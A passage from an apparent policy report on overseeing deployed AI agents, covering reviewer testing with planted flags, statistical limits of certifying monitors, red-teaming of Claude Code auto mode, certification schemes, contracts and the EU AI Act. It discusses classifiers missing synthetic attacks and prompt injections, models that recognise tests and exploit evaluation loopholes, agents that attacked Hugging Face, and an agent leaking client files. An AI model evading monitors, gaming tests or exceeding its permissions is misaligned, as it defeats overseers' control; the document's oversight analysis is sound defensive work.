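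|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Paying a new account or deleting records that have no backup | The scaffold holds the action and pauses the session | Trained staff, never the user alone | 30 minutes | The scaffold refuses the action and ends the session |
| Moderate | Sending an internal document to a known client | The scaffold holds the action while the agent does other work | The user, with the consequences on screen | The same working day | The scaffold refuses the action |
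| Minor | An unusual command whose effects are easy to undo | The action runs, and the scaffold logs it | Staff read a sample | One week | The team's manager receives a warning |

The time limit for responding to a severe flag has to cover ending the danger as well as starting the review. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company that measured only how quickly the review began would have counted this response as a success.

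On every shift, the operator should name one person who can stop the agent without asking a manager, and a deputy for when that person is away. Both people need the authority and the technical means to end a session and cancel its logins. The company should not penalise them for stopping an agent over a false alarm, or they will learn to wait.

Reviewers also need written rules on when they must escalate a case. If an agent has hidden what it did or tried to get around a refusal, the reviewer should tell the model's developer, because other customers use the same model. If the user looks like the attacker, the reviewer should send the case to someone outside that user's team. Reviewers should record a reason when they clear a severe flag, so that a second person can check some of those decisions later.

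Consumers have no finance team to review actions in the severe tier. Their product can refuse the action and make the user do it by hand, as auto mode does under its hard rules, or it can delay the action. An hour's delay before paying a new account would occasionally annoy people, but it would let them check the payment when they are no longer clicking through a task.

### Testing reviewers with planted flags

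An operator can't judge how well its reviewers find defects by asking them how confident they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who ran tests and inspected agents' work but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

The operator can measure reviewers' performance by planting flags whose correct answers it already knows. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows. They found no published test of this kind for the staff who review AI monitors' flags. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI monitors and so has an interest in more testing, but the gap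 is real. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its own human review step.

Suppose the operator plants 200 dangerous cases among the ordinary flags over ten weeks, and reviewers catch 170. Their detection rate is 85%, with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 80% to 90%. If they had caught 17 of 20, the rate would also be 85%, but the interval would be about 64% to 95%, too wide to distinguish a good team from a mediocre one.

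The result applies only to actions that the monitor has flagged. If the monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and reviewers catch 85% of the rest, reviewers catch 0.83 × 0.85, or about 71%, of all dangerous actions. The operator should also plant some harmless actions among those flagged, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 200 dangerous cases but also stop the agents' work.

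Approving a planted flag must not cause damage, so the operator can copy Anthropic's method of changing only what the reviewer sees. Someone outside the review team, perhaps from an outside firm, should write the planted flags and keep the answers. New flags should draw on recent incidents, or reviewers will learn to recognise the old ones.

Planted flags may still make reviewers look better than they are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research showing that planted defects can overstate detection. Planting also makes dangerous cases less rare, which probably helps reviewers notice them. If reviewers read 2,000 flags a week and one in 480 is real, they see about four real cases, and planting 20 more makes dangerous cases six times as common. The extra practice is useful, but the operator should treat 85% as an optimistic estimate for real cases.

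The average can also hide when reviewers miss flags. If 100 of the planted flags came early in a shift and 100 came late, reviewers might have caught 95 of the early ones but only 75 of the late ones. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, and the operator could respond by shortening shifts.

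## Testing one protocol for thousands of deployments

An operator can test its own reviewers by planting flags. Its customers and insurers want to know whether the whole protocol works, but they can't run tests inside every company they deal with, so they may ask for a certificate. For the company with the invoice agent, a certifier might vouch for the model, the protocol as the company has set it up, or the way its staff follow their written procedure.

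| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | No finite set of tests | How it behaves with tools, data and instructions that nobody tried |
| The protocol works in a stated configuration | Planted attacks and ordinary tasks, run in that configuration | Very rare failures, attacks unlike the planted ones, and the effect of later changes |
| The operator follows a procedure | Records, interviews and watching staff at work | Whether the procedure catches anything |

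The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is properly controlled. It made this argument in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board. A test of a stated configuration can support the claim that it is properly controlled, but the strength of that support depends on the number of runs.

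### What clean runs can prove

Suppose a protocol fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest *p* not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

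The table applies it to customers' agents that take 100 million actions a day, with each run testing one ordinary action.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The real number of failures could be zero in every row. But even after three million clean runs, a tester couldn't reliably tell a perfect protocol from one that fails 100 times a day. At the illustrative $1 a run, 300 million runs would cost $300 million.

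Testers learn more from each run if they plant an attack in it, because most ordinary runs contain nothing for the monitor to catch. A monitor that catches 300 out of 300 planted attacks has a miss rate of at most about 1%. If customers' agents attempt 1,000 dangerous calls a day, as in the earlier example, the monitor misses at most about ten of them. This bound is tighter than the one from three million ordinary runs, and it takes a ten-thousandth as many runs. However, it relies on a guess about how many calls are dangerous, and it assumes the planted attacks are as hard to catch as real ones.

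### Five thousand configurations

A developer with 5,000 operators could run 300 tests on each operator's configuration, or 1.5 million in all. If every test passes, the upper bound on the failure rate for each configuration is 1%. Pooling the tests gives a much lower bound of two in a million, but that applies to each configuration only if all 5,000 are alike.

If failure rates differ between configurations, the pooled figure is an upper bound only on the average rate, with every configuration counted equally. One configuration could fail once in 100 actions while the other 4,999 never failed, and the average would still be two in a million. Applied to 100 million actions a day, the pooled figure implies at most 200 failures, but if the faulty configuration belonged to a large company with a tenth of the traffic, it alone would cause 100,000.

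The developer could save money by testing a random sample of configurations. Suppose it picks 300 of the 5,000, tests each one thoroughly enough to expose any fault, and finds none. About 50 of the 5,000 could still be faulty, because a random sample of 300 would miss all 50 about 4.5% of the time. If the tests catch only 80% of the faulty configurations in the sample, the number rises to about 60. A regulator could conclude that most operators are probably fine, but an operator outside the sample would know only that its own configuration is probably not faulty.

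Repeating the same attack creates a similar problem. Anthropic found no successful prompt injections in 720 attempts, which gives a bound of 0.4% if all the attempts count as independent, or 4% if only the 72 scenarios do. A common correction for cases in between divides the number of attempts by 1 + 9*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how closely the ten repeats of one scenario agree, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). If *ρ* is 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, for a bound of about 2.3%. Nobody can estimate *ρ* from these results, because every attempt failed. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that a researcher's attacks on auto mode later succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

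### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% in a two-week pilot. Anthropic describes three sets of attacks, which covered broad failures, attempts to send data out and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Both miss rates combine these shared attacks with others that Anthropic had never seen.

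The unseen attacks matter most, because a developer can tune a classifier to catch known examples. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, a new version that caught half of those and newly missed 2% of the rest would miss 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks.

The margin of error is harder to judge because Anthropic published the miss rates without the number of attacks, and Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods without giving any rates. If there were 100 attacks, a 7% miss rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. With 1,000 attacks, the interval would be about 6% to 9%.

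A monitor's miss rate depends on the mix of dangerous actions it faces, so even an exact figure from a test set would not be the miss rate on real traffic. A monitor that misses 2% of blatant attacks and 20% of overeager actions would miss 5.6% of the dangerous actions in a test set where 80% are blatant attacks and the rest are overeager. If 90% of the dangerous actions in real traffic are overeager and the rest are blatant attacks, the same monitor would miss 18.2%.

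Anthropic says the synthetic attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real miss rate could be lower, since most dangerous actions are not designed to get past a monitor. It could also be higher, because an agent that makes an honest mistake may do something that looks ordinary. The classifier's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions was measured on an earlier version, so it doesn't establish which is true.

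The mix can even determine whether an update is an improvement. Apollo's updated classifier caught some attacks that the old one missed, but missed a small share of those the old one caught. If the same proportions held for an operator whose old classifier missed only 2% of dangerous actions, the update would raise that miss rate to about 3%. The update would break even at an old miss rate of just under 4%.

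A certifier also has to define a miss. Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent makes a risky change or wait until the agent executes or publishes it. If an agent writes a harmful script and the monitor blocks it only when the agent tries to run it, one tester might count a catch and another a miss. Apollo also asks what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that lasts days. Two products' miss rates are comparable only if their testers answered these questions the same way.

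### Models that recognise tests

A test of an agent's behavior is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently knew they were being scored.

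Suppose a model behaves better when it recognises a test, though recognition does not necessarily have this effect. If the model recognises a share *r* of the tests, only *n*(1 − *r*) runs are informative and the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)), though the tester will rarely know *r*. With three million clean runs and a model that recognises 99% of tests, the bound is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises all of them, clean runs provide no bound.

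Planted attacks avoid part of this problem. When Apollo inserts a dangerous action into a record, the agent's good behaviour during tests cannot hide a weakness in the monitor. This measures how often the monitor misses the actions that Apollo wrote, but not how often the agent would attempt something dangerous or how well it would disguise the attempt.

The monitor is usually a language model too, so it might be stricter with a record that looks like a test. Testers can reduce that risk by taking a real session and changing as little as possible, much as Anthropic did in its study of human reviewers.

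### Four ways to certify

| Method | What the certifier tests | What the certificate covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference configuration | One exact combination of model, scaffold, tools and permissions | Operators who use that combination unchanged | Many operators will want to change something |
| Permitted range of settings | Selected combinations within set limits | Any operator within the limits | A fault may need a combination that nobody tried |
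| Random inspection | The live configurations of randomly chosen operators | The likely share of faulty configurations | It says little about an operator outside the sample |
| Continuous measurement | Planted actions in live work | The protocol as operators currently run it | Small operators accumulate evidence slowly |

Testing a fixed reference configuration gives the clearest result, but the certificate lapses when the operator adds a tool or the developer replaces the model. The operator then needs one of the retests described earlier.

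A permitted range is more practical for operators but harder to test. Ten on-off settings make 1,024 combinations, so testing each one 300 times would take 307,200 runs. Six well-chosen combinations can cover all four on-off states of every pair of settings in only 1,800 runs, but they could miss a fault that appears only when three settings are combined. For example, the invoice agent might be safe until it can do all three of the following: edit the supplier list, remember earlier sessions and read whole contracts.

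Random inspection shows what operators are using only if it is unannounced, because an operator with a week's notice can tighten its permissions for the visit. The certifier also needs a full list of deployments to sample from, and many companies don't have a full list of even their own agents.

Continuous measurement avoids both problems. The developer or operator adds dangerous actions to the monitor's input, and the scaffold discards them whether or not the monitor flags them. One planted action per 100,000 calls would be 1,000 a day across all customers. If the monitor normally missed 7% of them, a rise to 10% would be detectable within a day.

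But at one planted action per 100,000 calls, an average operator, with 20,000 of the 100 million daily calls, would receive one every five days and need about four years to collect 300. Planting one per 1,000 calls would reduce that to 15 days. The software should remove flags on planted actions before they reach the operator's reviewers, unless it is also testing the reviewers. Customers would also have to let someone insert false actions into their monitoring, and a bug that executed one could be disastrous.

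For payments and deletions, an operator should probably use a fixed reference configuration, so that the initial test is meaningful, and continuously measure whether the protocol still works by planting actions for it to catch. For work that people can easily undo, a permitted range of configurations is good enough.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 test

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the rules for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) presents those rules as a way to make certification consistent and credible.

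NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of them. Auditors must use interviews, observation, documents and records. They first study the design of the management system, then check whether it works and whether the organisation follows its own policies. They return at least once a calendar year and carry out a full recertification in the third year.

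None of those required methods involves planting a forged invoice, so an auditor could confirm that the company with the invoice agent has assessed the risk of fraud, named a reviewer and kept records of past flags without finding out whether the monitor catches fraud. The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so the company can advertise a certified management system but not a certified agent.

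Two of the rules would be useful in a scheme for control protocols. According to NABCB, sampling is not appropriate when an organisation's sites carry out different activities. That is also a good reason not to let a test of one agent stand for an unrelated one. A client must also disclose in advance if it can't show auditors some records for confidentiality reasons. If the certifier decides it can't audit the system properly without them, the audit can't go ahead. Under a similar rule, a bank that refused to show anyone its agents' logs would not be certified on its policies alone.

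AIUC-1, launched in 2025, comes closer to testing a protocol. It covers particular agents and has more than 50 controls for risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Currently, outside auditors assess the controls, and AIUC tests the agent, then reviews the results and issues the certificate. One of the auditors, the standards company BSI, assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The auditors' work therefore mostly supports the claim that an operator follows a procedure, while AIUC's tests support the claim about the configuration.

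In one of AIUC's examples, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The operator has to show that it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits its transactions and records its tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its role. For the invoice agent, this test provides much better evidence than an interview with the finance director.

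The standard requires these tool-call tests at least every three months, but the requirement does not specify a number of runs or a maximum acceptable miss rate. A tester who ran 30 attacks, none of which succeeded, could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. An operator that makes four changes a month will make about a dozen between quarterly tests.

In the July 2026 version, some of the controls that most resemble a control protocol are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving users a way to intervene. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplementary control. An operator can therefore hold the certificate without some of the steps a control protocol depends on, so a buyer should ask which controls the audit covered.

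AIUC-1 also requires operators to decide which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in performance on evaluations as an example threshold. That threshold would be too loose for a monitor. If the share of attacks it caught fell from 95% to 88%, the drop would be less than 10%, but the share it missed would more than double.

The operator also strongly influences what the certificate covers. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest, which is sensible. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only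 the annual audit.

### Who pays the auditor

Zeltser's more serious objection is to AIUC's business model. The company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives AIUC an incentive to test carefully for failures that would lead to insured losses, but a weaker one for failures that harm people who have no claim under the policy.

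ISO/IEC 42006 separates these roles more strictly by barring certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI or recommending particular solutions. That rule does not cover AIUC-1, and Schellman describes AIUC's own team helping clients with an initial assessment of gaps in their controls. This help probably makes certified agents safer, but AIUC then has to judge systems it helped prepare.

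AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". This could happen if all 5,000 operators pass the same set of planted attacks, because an attack missing from the set could work against all of them and repeating the tests would not reveal it. A certifier should keep some attacks secret, replace them regularly and buy some from other testers.

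Lawmakers can also regulate who carries out audits. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would make auditors easier to hold to account, but a qualified auditor can still run a weak test. If the law only requires an audit, a developer could comply by having the auditor read its policies. The law should therefore also specify which claim the auditor has to verify, what access the auditor gets to live configurations, and how many test runs must support the result.

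## Dividing the duties between developer and operator

Even a law that specified what an auditor must verify would not settle who must perform each step. If the invoice agent pays a thief, the fault may lie with the company that set its permissions, the developer that ran the monitor or whoever ignored the alert. A duty is easiest to enforce on someone who has the information and power to perform it and loses money if it isn't performed. Inside a laboratory, one company meets all three conditions.

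| Duty | Who has the information | Who has the power | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set permissions | The operator, which knows what the task needs | The operator; the developer sets the defaults | The operator and anyone whose money or data the agent can reach |
| Keep logs | The developer has the model's reasoning; the operator has the effects | Each controls its own records | Usually the operator, which has to investigate |
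| Run the monitor | The developer knows the model; the operator knows the business | The developer on its servers; the operator in its scaffold | The operator |
| Hold actions | The operator | Whoever runs the scaffold or gateway | The operator and the people affected |
| Review flags | The operator, unless the model is at fault | Whoever may read the records | The operator |
| Report incidents | Whoever notices first, often the developer | Developer and operator | The people affected, who learn too late to protect themselves |
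| Stop the agent | The developer can see trouble at many customers; the operator knows what stopping will disrupt | The developer, the cloud company and the operator | The operator, whether the agent stops too late or needlessly |
| Update the protocol | The developer knows how the model has changed; the operator knows its own settings | Each for its own part | The operator |

The operator bears most of the cost, but the developer often has information or power that the operator lacks.

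### The comparison with cloud computing

Cloud providers and their customers already divide security duties under the *shared-responsibility model*, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures whatever it puts there. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) notes that many early customers wrongly thought Amazon would protect their data. Operators could make the same mistake about a developer's monitor, especially if the monitor only sends alerts and they have not arranged to receive them.

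The comparison fails because the developer can change how the model behaves, while the operator is responsible for the result. A rented disk stores files in much the same way from month to month. But if a new version of a model starts treating payment reminders as permission to pay, the invoice company can lose money without having changed anything. OpenAI promised in the May 2025 edition of its services agreement to notify customers of updates that materially reduced what the service could do. A model that pays too readily has lost no functionality, so the company might receive no notice. The current agreement, dated January 2026, has a similar clause, according to ConductAtlas, a website that uses software to track companies' terms.

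Fault is also harder to assign than in cloud computing. A cloud customer that makes a private folder public has failed to secure its part. But SiliconANGLE describes an agent with legitimate access to Salesforce and email that sends customer records to the wrong person. Every permission was valid, so this could happen even if the developer and operator had both secured their layers. Only the developer can train the model to be more careful, but the operator is the one that knows who should have received the records.

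SiliconANGLE therefore proposes dividing duties by following a decision from the original request to the recovery from any damage. It separates *responsibility* for performing a task, *accountability* for the result, and *liability* for the cost. For example, a developer may be responsible for running a monitor, while the operator remains accountable for the payment and the contract determines who is liable.

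### What the developers' contracts require

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what the company's "dots" (autonomous agents) and related features do on their behalf. Users must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. ConductAtlas recorded this clause as new on 30 September 2026.

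Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where human review is appropriate before using or sharing an output. A tool call is presumably an output, so an operator that wants a person to review a call before it runs needs a scaffold that can delay the call until the review is done.

These clauses do not specify a monitor, a log or a response time. An operator that skimmed its agents' work every Monday could argue that this was appropriate oversight, and the disagreement might emerge only after an accident.

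Developers have broad rights to inspect customers' content. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let it use that content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it review the data it keeps from its most capable models, although Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers eligible customers an alternative. When Amazon or Google hosts Anthropic's other models, Anthropic has no technical access to customers' prompts and outputs, so the cloud company may be the only party besides the customer able to investigate.

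Both developers can also suspend a customer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed this if the law required it, if the customer broke the rules, or to prevent a "Security Emergency", which included a credible risk of harm to a third party. According to ConductAtlas, the current agreement lists similar grounds. Anthropic can suspend a customer over a threat to its services, a breach of law or policy, or certain legal, cost and supplier problems. It accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. The suspension clauses give both developers a right to intervene but do not oblige either to use it.

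The operator pays for most harm. OpenAI and Anthropic generally cap their liability at the customer's previous twelve months of fees and exclude lost profits, though OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes exceptions such as gross negligence. Anthropic promises to defend customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over other harm done by the customers' agents. In return, customers must defend Anthropic against claims related to data they supplied, and the cap does not apply to this duty. If a bank's client sued Anthropic over leaked records, the bank might therefore have to pay without limit. Exceptions apply in some cases, such as when Anthropic has broken the law or the contract.

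Anthropic's liability cap is even lower for beta services, at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Safeguards can be beta services, so an operator may recover almost nothing if a new monitor fails.

Consumers get similar terms, with lower limits on liability. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all actions Claude takes for them and should not rely on those actions without checking them. The terms limit the company's liability to six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, unless local law provides more.

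### Singapore's framework and the cyber agencies' advice

Government guidance also puts most of the duties on operators. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework has four parts, under which organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable end users to act responsibly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. The framework covers operators that use another company's agents as well as those that build their own.

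Like the contracts, this makes the operator responsible for the agent, but it gives more guidance on what to do beforehand. The operator can follow much of this guidance by restricting permissions and appointing reviewers. It can test a model it rents, but it cannot correct the model's underlying behaviour.

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published joint guidance with the National Security Agency and cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies, as quoted by the technology company TinyFish, advise organisations to assume AI agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that organisations should never give agents unrestricted access to sensitive data and should use them only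 for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

A bank that followed this advice would not let an agent read clients' credit histories. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* notes that the guidance is for high-impact systems that support governments and critical infrastructure, which in many countries includes banking. The advice is sensible because it relies on permissions, which the operator controls. But developers are selling agents for this kind of work, and a bank that buys one needs to know who will respond when it goes wrong.

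### A Friday night at the bank

Suppose a bank's agent is checking new clients overnight. It runs in the bank's own scaffold, which lets it contact any website. The developer's monitor can send alerts but cannot stop the agent's conversations, and the bank has zero data retention.

| Time | What happens | Clients' files sent, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 21:00 | The agent cannot open a scanned passport, so it uploads the client's file to a free conversion website. It continues at one file a minute | 1 |
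| 21:10 | The monitor flags the uploads and emails the address on the bank's account, a purchasing mailbox that nobody reads at weekends | 10 |
| 22:00 | An employee of the developer sees that nobody has answered. She has no phone number for the bank and cannot tell whether it has approved the website | 60 |
| 23:30 | A network engineer at the bank notices the traffic, but another department owns the agent and he has no authority to stop it | 150 |
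| Saturday, 01:00 | He reaches a manager, who ends the session and cancels the agent's login | 240 |
| 02:00 | The bank asks the developer which files the agent sent, but the developer kept no transcripts. The bank's own log lists the uploads without the clients' names | 240 |
| Monday, 09:00 | The purchasing team reads the alert | 240 |

The developer could argue that it warned the bank at 21:10. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a formal notice to a customer's account email takes effect as soon as OpenAI sends it. Anthropic's terms require the notice to be received, but not read.

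At 22:00 the employee also has to decide whether she may suspend the bank's access. A clause like OpenAI's would clearly allow it because of the risk to clients. Anthropic's grounds for suspension apply less clearly to an agent's honest mistake, so she might have to judge whether the bank was breaking privacy law. If the bank uses one API key for everything, suspending that key could also stop the agents that answer calls about stolen cards.

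The contract lacks a clause that names a person the developer can phone at any hour and requires the developer to suspend the agent if nobody answers within 15 minutes. With a separate key for this agent, the developer could have stopped it at 21:25, after about 25 files. The gap in the contract therefore accounts for roughly 215 of the 240 files.

The bank shares the blame for the delay, because its engineer could see the problem but could not act on it. Similarly, in the Cisco survey reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 42% of respondents said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it.

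Better preparation could have prevented the whole leak. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber recommends human approval for external communications and a log that the agent cannot alter. A scaffold that held uploads to unfamiliar websites would have stopped the first file. A fuller log would have shown who the clients were by Saturday morning, when the bank may already have had a legal deadline for reporting the leak.

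If the leak costs the bank $2 million and the bank paid the developer $300,000 over the previous year, it can normally recover at most that $300,000, or 15% of its loss. To recover even that, it would have to show that the developer broke the contract, which is difficult when the developer wasn't required to intervene. The bank must also ask the website to delete the files, decide whether the night's other checks are valid, and choose someone to approve restarting the agent.

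### A compulsory minimum or the operator's discretion

The best argument for a compulsory minimum is that the 240 clients had no say in how the bank supervised its agent. An operator that ignores losses to outsiders will spend too little on preventing them. Operators that neglect oversight are also the least likely to adopt the minimum voluntarily. If the developer requires it of every operator, a careful bank doesn't have to compete with one that saves money by leaving its alerts unread. The developer may also be the first to know that a new model needs closer supervision.

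Operators have good reasons to want discretion. A developer doesn't know which websites a bank has approved or which of the bank's agents answer urgent calls. A rule written for banks would burden a two-person firm whose agent sorts photographs, and a bad rule would disrupt thousands of customers at once. Large customers can also force a developer to back down, as they did over Anthropic's data-retention rule.

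A short list of minimum requirements would avoid most of these objections. For agents that handle money or sensitive data, the developer could require the operator to have a contact who answers at any hour, a separate key for each agent, a log the agent cannot alter, and a working monitor. None of these requires the developer to understand the operator's business. The developer could test the contact with a monthly alert and withhold access to its newest models if nobody replied. It would need an auditor to check logs kept on the operator's own machines. The operator would still choose which actions to hold for review and who reviews them.

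A developer could also offer a higher cap on its liability to operators that keep the minimum required safeguards running. OpenAI already does something similar by withdrawing its protection against intellectual property claims over outputs if API customers disable or fail to use relevant safety features. Developers have little reason to volunteer a higher cap, but a large bank might be able to negotiate one. The developer would then have more to lose from a bad model update.

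The allocation below follows the first table, but gives consumers only what they can realistically do.

| Duty | Developer | Cloud company | Operator | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set permissions | Provide restrictive defaults | Enforce the limits the operator sets | Decide what each agent may reach and spend | Choose which accounts to connect |
| Keep logs | Keep model records as the contract allows | Store records where the agent cannot alter them | Record tool calls and their effects | None; the developer keeps the history |
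| Run the monitor | Monitor the model's behaviour | Keep any gateway monitor it hosts running | Add rules for its own business | Leave it on |
| Hold actions | Provide the mechanism, and use it in hosted runtimes | Hold traffic at its gateway if the operator asks | Choose which actions wait | Confirm unusual payments after a delay |
| Review flags | Review possible faults in the model | Review faults in its platform | Review the rest | Answer prompts that explain the consequences |
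| Report incidents | Warn every affected customer | Report platform failures and preserve records | Tell the developer and the people affected | Report to the developer and, for payments, the bank |
| Stop the agent | Pause a faulty model, or one agent if its operator does not answer | Cut off the agent's machine or network on request | Stop its own agents at any hour | Use one clear control to disconnect the agent |
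| Update the protocol | Announce changes in behaviour and retest standard configurations | Announce changes to its platform | Retest its own configuration | Install updates |

For consumers, the developer has to take on much of the operator's work. A person who connects an agent to a bank account has no security team and probably cannot judge a model update. Yet OpenAI tells anyone who lets an agent make purchases to provide suitable guidance, monitor the accounts and promptly report errors to the payment provider.

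## Using the law to require monitoring by operators

If an operator ignores a developer's alerts, the developer can rely only on their contract, and it may not want to lose the customer. A law can require monitoring from every operator, including one that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Few legislatures have done this. Bengio and colleagues report that most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

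Under the Act, the operator is usually the *deployer*. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. For a product like Claude Code, the provider is the developer.

### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 lists the duties of companies that deploy *high-risk* systems, a legal category that leaves out many agents. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor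 and the authorities.

At the bank in the Friday-night example, a network engineer could see the problem but had no authority to stop the agent. Article 26 would require the bank to give someone that authority, but it doesn't require that person to be on duty on a Friday night.

Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically records events useful for identifying risks and monitoring its operation. The Act lists specific events only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it is unclear whether a log like the bank's, which listed uploads without clients' names, would meet this requirement. The six-month rule covers only the logs that each company controls. A developer with a zero-data-retention contract may have none to keep, so the operator has to make sure that its own scaffold records enough.

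Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can understand, override and safely stop them. The provider can build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Deployers may supply some of this data, but the article doesn't give the provider a right to their transcripts. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for this monitoring, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

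Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deployer must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. The provider must file its own report within 15 days, or within ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident, so a provider that wants to repair a faulty monitor overnight may have to notify them first.

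The leak of 240 clients' files would probably count as a serious incident because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. A fraudulent payment of €18,400 might not be serious enough. A payment that the monitor blocked would not count, since it caused no harm. Authorities will therefore learn about some of the monitors' worst failures, but little about how often monitors succeed or miss something less serious.

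### Whether monitoring includes holding an action

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", but it does not specify an interval or response time. The best argument that it requires live monitoring comes from Article 14, which says people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use and interrupt it. The ability to interrupt the system is of little use to an operator that reviews its work days later.

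However, Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A sensible reading would require closer monitoring where harm can occur more quickly. Daily review may be enough for a tool that ranks job applicants a week before interview invitations go out, but an agent that emails rejections overnight needs a person or an automated system monitoring it as it works.

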